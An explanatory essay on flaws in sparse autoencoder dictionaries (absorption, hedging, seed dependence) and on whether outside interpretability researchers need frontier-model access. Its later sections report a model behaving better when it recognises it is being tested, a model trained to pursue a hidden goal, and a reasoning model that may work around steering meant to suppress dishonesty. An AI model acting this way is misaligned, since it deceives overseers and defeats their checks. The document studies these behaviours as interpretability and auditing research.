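An inner level is in effect a narrow dictionary, so it hedges. In the example above, tilting the parent's latent 13 degrees towards the child lowers the inner level's error from 0.05 to 0.038. But it gives the full dictionary an error of about 0.011, because the parent's latent adds some of the child when the child is absent, and the child's latent cannot subtract it. The total of 0.049 is slightly below the correct solution's 0.05, so training favours some tilt.

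*Feature Hedging* proposes a modified version, the balance Matryoshka SAE, which multiplies each level's loss by a weight $\beta_m$. A weight of 1 at every level gives the standard Matryoshka SAE, while a weight of 0 at all the inner levels gives an ordinary dictionary. The example shows the effect on hedging. If each latent's encoder and decoder share a direction and nothing rewards absorption, the best tilt θ for an inner weight β satisfies

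$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{\beta}{2(1+\beta)}.$$

The tilt is 13 degrees for a very large β, 7 degrees for a β of 1 and about 3 degrees for a β of 0.25. Lowering β therefore reduces hedging, but it also does less to discourage absorption. Because the two faults change the parent's encoder in opposite directions, they can roughly cancel at the right β.

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso tested this on artificial data with one parent and three equally common children. With an inner weight of 0.25, the dictionary matched the true features almost perfectly. They started training from the correct solution, so the experiment shows that this weight preserves a good dictionary, but not that training would find one.

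When they then made the children unequally common, appearing in 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's occurrences, no single weight worked for all three. At the best weight, about 0.17, the parent's latent still contained some of the most common child and still showed slight absorption by the rarest. Concepts in a language model will rarely have equally common children, so some of both faults should remain there too.

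On Gemma 2 2B, the researchers used five levels, from 128 to 32,768 latents, and set each level's weight to a fixed multiple of the next larger level's. With a multiplier of 0.75, the weights run from 1 at the outermost level down to about 0.32 at the innermost. They trained ten dictionaries for each multiplier, each from a different seed. Dictionaries trained with a multiplier of around 0.75 did better on sparse probing, feature splitting and TPP than either ordinary dictionaries or standard Matryoshka SAEs, and they still did well on absorption.

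SCR, however, favoured higher multipliers, which puzzled the researchers because SCR and TPP are supposed to measure the same thing. Given the later audit, neither the SCR nor the TPP result should count for much. The main evidence for 0.75 is then the probing and splitting results, where ten seeds make a lucky result less likely. None of these tests measures hedging directly, so it is also uncertain how much of the improvement came from reducing it. The researchers suggest that learning a separate weight for each latent might work better.

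Changing the weights does not fix seed dependence. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that the nested loss does not guarantee that the same useful latents recur across training runs or sparsity levels.

### Two designs from 2026

In *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) kept the Matryoshka design's nested loss but changed the training text. They replaced a random 30% of tokens with "..." before running the text through the language model, then trained the dictionary on the resulting activations. They reasoned that absorption depends on concepts often occurring together, so disrupting those patterns should reduce it.

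The table shows their absorption scores for Matryoshka SAEs with 4,096 latents. Higher scores mean less absorption.

| Model | Training text | L0 of 20 | L0 of 40 | L0 of 80 | L0 of 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | Unmasked | 86.1 | 91.6 | 94.7 | 97.4 |
| Pythia 160M | Masked | 88.5 | 93.5 | 96.4 | 98.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Unmasked | 90.8 | 97.4 | 99.0 | 99.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Masked | 94.6 | 98.8 | 97.3 | 99.0 |

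Masking helped at every L0 on Pythia, but only at the two lowest on Gemma. The differences are mostly small, and the results do not show how much they would vary with the seed. It is also unclear why masking should help with first letters, since replacing "short" removes both the word and its first letter and so does nothing to separate the two. A test on wider dictionaries, where absorption is usually worse, would be more informative.

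Narayanaswamy and colleagues also tested probes on data unlike their training examples, where dictionary probes had often done badly. At an L0 of 20, masking improved the average AUC by 2.4% for Gemma and 1.5% for Pythia. Probes on the original activations still performed better.

*Tree SAE* builds the hierarchy into the dictionary. Training assigns some latents to parents, and a child can fire only when its parent does. This rules out the usual form of absorption between them, in which the child fires but the parent does not. Cao and colleagues tested the design on GPT-2 small, with dictionaries of about 24,000 latents and L0 values from 32 to 80. It did about as well as the Matryoshka SAE on absorption and splitting, and it reconstructed activations more accurately than either the Matryoshka or TopK SAEs. The Matryoshka SAEs also had less absorption than the TopK ones, which supports the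 earlier finding with results from a separate team and a different model.

However, the rigid structure left many latents permanently inactive. Two latents that fire together are also not necessarily parent and child. In one dictionary, a latent for words such as "Republican" and "Democrat" fired only when a latent for times such as "morning" was also active. The time latent was firing weakly on political text unrelated to its usual meaning.

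### What Gemma Scope 2 adopted

Gemma Scope 2 combined Matryoshka training with a penalty on latents that fire very often, and it included some repeated seeds. McDougall and colleagues do not explain in their technical paper why they chose Matryoshka training. They mention it when describing how they initialized their multi-layer dictionaries, and again in an appendix showing that earlier latents tend to fire more often than later ones. They list whether Matryoshka SAEs help with feature splitting as an open question. They do not give the sizes or weights of the levels, so readers cannot tell whether the levels were balanced. They also report no absorption scores.

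The paper's reference list omits the Matryoshka paper, SAEBench and the outside studies of absorption, hedging and seed dependence. The team must still have known some of this work, because Nanda co-wrote the Matryoshka paper, and Nanda, McDougall and Arthur Conmy co-wrote SAEBench. Those results likely influenced the choice, but this is an inference from the overlap in authors.

McDougall and colleagues come closer to giving a reason for the frequency penalty, reporting that latents that fire less often tend to be easier to interpret, as the team had found before. They adapted the penalty from the team's previous work. An aggressive version could eliminate every latent that fired on more than 10% of tokens.

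With such a limit, no single latent can fire on every instance of a very common concept. If a concept is present on 15% of tokens and no latent fires on more than 10%, any single latent misses at least a third of the cases. The penalty also works against the nested loss, which encourages general latents that fire often.

The repeated seeds appear only in a note to the list of released dictionaries, with no explanation of their purpose or number. Their most obvious use is to measure seed dependence, and the team had discussed the single seed of the first Gemma Scope with Paulo and Belrose, but it is an inference that this discussion led to the repeats. Each larger group of dictionaries has repeats for only one combination of width and L0, so users cannot test how either setting affects the agreement between runs. They may be able to compare that agreement across layers and model sizes if the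 repeats use the same combination for each model.

McDougall and colleagues did not seem eager to pursue further repairs, writing that they were "less excited about fundamental research into new SAE architectures" than about tracing large circuits or debugging strange model behaviour. The team had already given such research lower priority earlier in 2025. They still encouraged others to compare dictionaries with simple baselines and to check whether latents combine independent features.

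### What Qwen-Scope left out

Qwen-Scope came out five months after Gemma Scope 2, but its training recipe is closer to OpenAI's from 2024. In *Qwen-Scope*, the Qwen Team describes ordinary TopK dictionaries with a small additional loss to reduce the number of permanently silent latents. The team mentions no nested levels, frequency penalty or repeated seeds in its description of the training.

The Qwen Team excluded extremely large activations, which it found most often in Qwen3 1.7B and 8B, especially on the first token of a text. Such activations can make a dictionary's most important latents hard to reproduce, so excluding them may have helped with seed dependence, though the team's stated reason was to keep training stable. Nothing in the recipe targets absorption, and until someone measures it, the safer assumption is that these dictionaries have gaps like those in other TopK dictionaries.

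## What access each finding needed and what frontier access would add

Anyone could check Qwen-Scope for absorption, because the test needs only the published dictionaries and the language models. Other faults are harder to study using only published files. But researchers established absorption, seed dependence and hedging without frontier access, the ability to inspect the weights and activations of the most capable closed or unreleased models.

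### What each team worked with

The table lists the teams behind six findings, what they had access to, and the largest language model they tested.

| Finding | Team | Access | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absorption | LASR Labs, University College London, Decode Research | Released dictionaries, plus a few of their own | Gemma 2 2B |
| Seed dependence | EleutherAI | Open weights and their own training | Llama 3 8B |
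| Hedging | University College London, FAR AI | Open weights and their own training | Gemma 2 2B |
| High explanation scores for random models | University of Bristol | Open weights and their own training | Pythia 6.9B |
| Weak probes | MIT and Google DeepMind | Released dictionaries | Gemma 2 9B |
| Weak detection and steering | Mostly Stanford | Released dictionaries | Gemma 2 9B |

Researchers can detect absorption in a finished dictionary. To test for seed dependence or hedging, they have to train new dictionaries, which takes the language model's weights, a supply of text and some computing time. The experiments that showed what causes absorption and hedging used artificial data and no language model.

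None of the papers that established the three faults lists an author at a frontier laboratory. Chanin and colleagues did the absorption work in the LASR Labs programme, and one of them had no institutional affiliation. Paulo and Belrose had a grant from Open Philanthropy and computing time from the cloud company CoreWeave. The hedging project ran through MATS, a training programme for new researchers, with partial funding from a British research council.

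### Llama Scope's part

Llama Scope contributed little to the discovery of these faults. The absorption paper appeared in September 2024, a month before Llama Scope, and its Llama results came from small dictionaries the team had trained itself. The later papers on seed dependence and hedging do not cite Llama Scope. Both teams needed sets of dictionaries that differed in only one respect, so they would have had to train their own anyway.

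The suite was more useful for checking results from elsewhere. Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their main probing tests on it, so their negative result does not depend on Google DeepMind's dictionaries alone. Delisle and Tan checked it and other suites for inflated accuracy scores and found it almost unaffected.

The Fudan group also built on Llama Scope with Llama Scope R1, released in February 2025 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to reason (Neuronpedia, *DeepSeek-R1-Dist-Llama-8B*, 2025). Researchers could use both suites to compare absorption in a base model and in a reasoning model derived from it, though differences in how the dictionaries were trained would complicate the comparison.

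### What the experiments cost

The papers give the hardware or the number of training tokens, but not the total computation. We can estimate it roughly, because training a network takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, and running one takes about two.

Each of Paulo and Belrose's Pythia dictionaries has 32,768 latents, each with 768 encoder and 768 decoder weights, for a total of about 50 million parameters. Training one on 8 billion tokens takes about 6 × 50 million × 8 billion = 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations. Running the first half of Pythia 160M to produce the activations adds about 0.7 × 10¹⁸.

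The table gives similar estimates for other work. The times assume a single Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip, running at 40% of its peak speed.

| Work | Operations | Time on one H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring hedging in one dictionary with 65,536 latents for Gemma 2 2B | 3 × 10¹⁸ | 2 hours |
| Nine Pythia dictionaries with different seeds | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 20 hours |
| The part of Gemma Scope that Chanin and colleagues audited | 2 × 10²¹ | 2 months |
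| All of Gemma Scope | Over 6 × 10²² | 5 years |

The third row assumes five sparsity levels for each layer and width. The last row uses Lieberum and colleagues' statement that the suite took over a fifth of GPT-3's training computation. Actual costs would be higher, because the estimates leave out evaluation, failed runs and the many settings each team tried, and because small models tend to leave a chip partly idle. Even if the first two figures are ten times too low, a university group could afford the work. The hedging team used one H100 per dictionary, and Chanin and colleagues used one older A100 for each of theirs.

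The third row is the most relevant to whether outsiders needed Google DeepMind. Eight H100s could train those dictionaries in about eight days, so a well-funded nonprofit could have made them. Storage would have been harder, because the activations for 8 billion tokens at one layer of Gemma 2 2B fill about 74 terabytes at the precision Google DeepMind used, although EleutherAI's software avoids storing them. Google DeepMind's release still saved Chanin and colleagues a great deal of money and engineering.

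Research that needs autoencoders at every layer and site depends more on such releases. Lieberum and colleagues considered a comprehensive suite essential for tracing circuits in larger models, and said the high cost of training one was the main limit on research outside industry.

### Why small models were enough

The best reason to think frontier access was unnecessary is that the explanations for absorption and hedging depend little on the language model. Absorption requires nested features and pressure for sparsity. Hedging requires correlated features and too few latents, or too few that can fire at once. Dictionaries trained on any model whose features meet these conditions should have the same faults. Larger models presumably represent more nested and correlated concepts, so there is no obvious reason for the faults to disappear.

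These are still predictions. Absorption was milder in some toy experiments than in others, so the theory gives much stronger support to the claim that absorption will occur in a frontier model than to any claim about how often it will occur.

Seed dependence has weaker theoretical support. Different runs can reach different dictionaries because the loss has many local optima, but we can't predict from this how different the dictionaries will be. Paulo and Belrose remark that one might have expected the optima to share more features than they did. Only experiments can show what share of latents will recur across seeds in a much larger model.

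Small models also let researchers use artificial data and compare latents with the true features, which nobody can do for a frontier model. Training a dictionary took little enough compute to repeat. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 dictionaries that differed only in their starting weights, which revealed more about the effect of those weights than one dictionary for a much more capable model would have. The hedging team trained ten dictionaries for each version of its proposed repair.

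Several independent teams have also found absorption in Gemma, Llama, Qwen, Mistral and GPT-2 models. Paulo and Belrose found no evidence of it in their dictionaries for Pythia's MLP outputs, but they caution that the available test was designed for the residual stream and might miss absorption elsewhere. Until someone adapts the test, the case that absorption is universal is strong only for the residual stream.

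### What the outside work owed to the laboratories

Anthropic noticed some of the symptoms first. Its 2023 paper described feature splitting and the Arabic latent that missed a common prefix. Chanin and colleagues also credit two Anthropic reports from 2024. The Claude 3 Sonnet paper noted that latents compared poorly with known measures of the same concept, and a July update, published two months before the absorption paper, briefly examined recall and found it worse than expected.

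Chanin and colleagues, the outside team, showed why ordinary training tends to cause low recall. A report of low recall alone would not have established whether better training would solve the problem.

Outside researchers also relied on methods the laboratories had published. The seed study used OpenAI's TopK design. For the hedging experiments, the researchers set the dictionaries' initial weights following an April 2024 Anthropic update and used BatchTopK, a method from a paper that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind co-wrote with two outside researchers.

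Nanda co-wrote the Matryoshka SAE paper, SAEBench, the probing study, and Leask and colleagues' work on dictionary width. Counting all four as outside findings would exaggerate the field's independence. But they used open-weight models, so Nanda's contribution was time, judgement and experience. Some of that experience may well have come from working at a frontier laboratory.

Training programmes are a less reliable sign of influence, because only some of their mentors work at frontier laboratories. MATS, which describes itself as an independent programme that connects emerging researchers with mentors, lists the hedging paper by Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso among its alumni's work. The paper's only senior affiliation is FAR AI, a nonprofit.

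Private information also helped once, when Google DeepMind's team told Paulo and Belrose that Gemma Scope used a single seed. The company could have told everyone this by adding a line to the release notes.

### Whether the faults persist in larger models

The direct evidence comes only from fairly small models. The largest model tested for absorption in the work described here is a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters, which Dalili and Mahdavi studied. The tests for hedging go up to models with about 2 billion parameters and autoencoders with 65,536 latents, a limit that *Feature Hedging* attributes to a shortage of computing power.

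Seed dependence has been the easiest fault to study in larger models, but it is unclear whether model size itself makes it worse. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap between runs for Llama 3 8B than for Pythia 160M, and they conclude that dictionaries seem to diverge with scale. However, they kept the ratio of latents to dimensions roughly constant, so the Llama dictionaries had four times as many latents. Adding latents lowers the overlap even when the model is always Pythia, so the number of latents could explain some or all of the difference.

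Training length could also explain some of the difference in overlap between Pythia and Llama. If both sets of dictionaries were trained on about 8 billion tokens, each Pythia latent had around 244,000 tokens and each Llama latent only 61,000. Longer training increased the overlap on Pythia, so the Llama dictionaries may have been less fully trained.

Delisle and Tan's results also suggest that overlap need not fall as models get larger. The share of latents that recurred in GPT-2, one of the smallest models they studied, was near the bottom of the range for models with up to 9 billion parameters. However, they trained on much less data than Paulo and Belrose.

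A better test would train dictionaries with 32,768 and 131,072 latents for both Pythia 160M and Llama 3 8B, with two seeds for each combination. The missing Llama pair would take four or five days on one H100 by the method used above, if both runs shared the same activations. The results would separate the effect of width from that of the model.

Comparisons between models of different sizes would still need careful interpretation. A larger model probably represents more features, so a dictionary with the same ratio of latents to dimensions may not cover the same share of them. The fairest comparison would match each dictionary's width to the number of features in its model, but nobody knows that number for any language model.

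### Dictionaries for the largest open-weight models

Researchers can test much larger systems without access to a closed model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 on an index of model performance, while the leading model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. A publicly available closed model had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

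Other estimates of the gap are somewhat larger. Epoch AI, a research group, uses its own index and puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?*, which compares 17 benchmarks, gives a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests with private questions. Developers may have tuned open models to the public tests, so the private ones are probably a better guide to general ability. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they had not released.

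Whichever figure is right, the gap between open and closed models is much smaller than the gap between the best open models and the ones used in most studies of these faults. Most research on absorption and hedging used Gemma 2 2B, a 2024 model with about one five-hundredth as many parameters as the largest open-weight models. Researchers who cannot afford to run the largest open models would not be helped by better access to closed ones.

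The interpretability company Goodfire has shown that dictionaries for very large models are feasible. In 2025, its *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* introduced two public dictionaries for the 671-billion-parameter model DeepSeek R1, one for general reasoning and one for mathematics. Because most independent researchers would struggle to run R1, Goodfire also published databases of the passages on which each latent fires most strongly. Like Neuronpedia's pages, these databases do not show the cases a latent misses.

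Goodfire later trained a dictionary for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which has a trillion parameters. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes how the company collected activations for 3 billion tokens at one layer. Ten machines with eight GPUs each took about six hours, or 480 GPU-hours. At an illustrative price of $3 per GPU-hour, that would cost about $1,400. The software was the difficult part, because programs designed to serve large models at high speed split long texts into pieces and mix different users' requests. The engineers had to record which token each activation belonged to and copy the data out without slowing the model. They estimated that a simpler approach on the same hardware would have taken nearly a week.

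The compressed activations took up 33 terabytes. At that rate, storing one site in each of Kimi K2's 61 layers would take about 2 petabytes. That is less than a tenth of the storage Google DeepMind used for Gemma Scope, but far more than most academic groups have.

Goodfire used the Kimi dictionary to steer the model's reasoning as it worked. The company's account gives examples of latents but no tests for absorption, seed dependence or hedging. Some of these tests would be cheap for anyone who already had the dictionary:

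- **Absorption:** SAEBench's version needs activations for a list of words and a linear probe for each letter. With 20,000 words in prompts of 40 tokens each, one of Goodfire's machines could produce the activations in about a minute.
- **Seed dependence:** A second dictionary could reuse the stored activations. If it had 131,072 latents, training it would take about a day on one H100, a small addition to the 480 GPU-hours already spent.
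- **Hedging:** The engineers would have to add latents to the dictionary and continue training both versions, again on the stored activations.

Results from a trillion-parameter model would be better evidence of whether the faults persist at scale than another study of Gemma 2 2B. Researchers would need engineers who can run such a model, but they wouldn't need help from the company that made it.

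Outsiders are also limited in what they can learn from a dictionary that someone else has prepared. Goodfire removed latents it considered harmful from its dictionaries for two Llama models, mostly ones related to graphic descriptions of crimes. Together with latents that never fire, these made up about 30% of the smaller model's dictionary and 3.5% of the larger one's. If a researcher searches a filtered dictionary for a dangerous concept and finds nothing, the reason may be that Goodfire removed the latent, not that training was faulty. Among the largest models *Qwen-Scope* covers, only the 27-billion-parameter one has dictionaries for its chat version. The dictionaries for the others are for base models, which behave differently from the assistants people use.

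### What only capable models can reveal

Finding a fault in a dictionary is a much smaller task than explaining why a model behaves dangerously. The spelling test works on Gemma 2 2B because the model can identify the letter a word starts with. Studying how a model conceals a plan requires a model that can make plans and has some reason to conceal them. Small models may not conceal plans at all, or may do it too clumsily to be informative.

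DeepSeek R1 gave some early signs that capable reasoning models respond differently to these tools. Goodfire's researchers usually steer a model by amplifying a latent from the first token of its response, but doing this from the start of R1's reasoning had no useful effect. They had to wait until R1 had written an opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about". More than 95% of R1's reasoning in English begins with "Okay,", and the researchers suspect the model treats this opening almost as part of the prompt.

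R1 also reacted unusually to strong steering. As a concept is amplified, other models become fixated on it and then incoherent. With some latents, R1 first returned to its original behaviour and became incoherent only at still higher strengths. The researchers tentatively suggest that the model detects that something has gone wrong and corrects itself. If so, it could also work around an attempt to suppress dishonest answers. Goodfire had not investigated either effect systematically, and there are few examples.

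In most models, extremely large activations appear near the start of a text, but in R1 they also appeared towards the end of that opening phrase. A training recipe that excluded only the first token would therefore still train on some of them, which could make the most important latents depend on the random seed, as Delisle and Tan found in smaller models.

These observations support studying capable models, but they do not show that closed weights are necessary. R1 was close to the frontier when it appeared, and Raschka puts it 130 days behind the best closed models.

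### What laboratories have learned from closed models

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Anthropic's study of Claude 3 Sonnet, gave early evidence of what very wide dictionaries contain and what they miss. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues reported latents for deception, flattery and insecure code, and changed the model's replies by amplifying some latents. The model could name every London borough, but a dictionary with 34 million latents had latents for only about 60% of them. The hedging team cites this work as evidence that even extremely wide dictionaries miss features, which is one of the conditions for hedging. Part of the evidence that hedging affects large models therefore came from a frontier laboratory, though Anthropic did not measure hedging itself.

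Circuit tracing goes beyond listing latents to show how they influence one another. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used transcoders to do this in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the researchers asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, latents for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". Replacing them with latents for California changed the answer to "Sacramento". The researchers got a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. None of the work on faults set out to explain behaviour and test the explanation by intervening.

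The technique has spread to open models, and Neuronpedia now includes a circuit tracer. Outsiders still cannot use the technique on the systems that most people talk to.

Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety report published with the model, gives an example that depends more clearly on a developer's access. Researchers compared the model's internal activity at different stages of its later training and found that some latents linked to fake or suspicious situations had become more active during tests for misbehaviour. When they suppressed representations of this kind, the model misbehaved more often in some tests, so part of its good behaviour may have come from recognizing that it was being tested.

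Someone with the finished weights could repeat the suppression experiment, but the comparison across training needs intermediate snapshots, which companies rarely release. EleutherAI published many for Pythia, but those models are too small for this question. The experiment also used sparse autoencoders that may have the same faults as the public ones. If suppressing a latent changes behaviour, that latent clearly affects behaviour, but absorption could mean that other latents also represent test recognition. The experiment would then underestimate the effect of test recognition.

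*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), another Anthropic project, compared levels of access more directly. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, failed. This is good evidence that access beyond a chat interface helps, but the successful teams had both the weights and the data, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. With only four teams, differences in skill could also have affected the results.

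### The argument over frontier access

Anthropic justified building frontier models in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) by arguing that some of the most serious problems might appear only in systems near human ability, and that progress on them would be hard or impossible without such systems. Some safety methods also work only with large models. The company acknowledged a difficult trade-off, because safety research at the frontier could speed up the development of dangerous technology.

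The history of sparse autoencoders supports only part of this argument. The training loss causes the method's flaws, so outside researchers could study them on small models. But claims about what a capable model conceals, or whether it recognizes a test, concern that particular model. The evidence from Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the kind Anthropic had in mind.

One objection is that safety research can make progress on existing systems. Two weeks after Anthropic's statement, the Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which called for a halt of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. It asked developers to focus on making current systems safer and easier to interpret. Much of the work described here fits that request, since most of the models involved were less capable than GPT-4. But the letter does not address the concern that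 new problems will appear in more capable systems, which have since been built.

Others accept that researchers need to look inside advanced models but dispute who should have that access. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued that outside auditors need access to weights, activations and training information. A company could provide this without publishing the weights, for example by letting auditors work on its secure computers or use an interface that reports the model's internal activity. On this view, the benefits of frontier access are a reason to share it with outsiders and do not by themselves justify building more powerful models.

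Lieberum and colleagues, working at a frontier laboratory, made the related complaint that much of the work on modern models had used proprietary ones, which made it harder for other researchers to build on. A company's result about its own model can be correct and still be hard to check. For example, no one outside Anthropic can test the London borough result by training a second dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet and seeing whether it misses the same boroughs.
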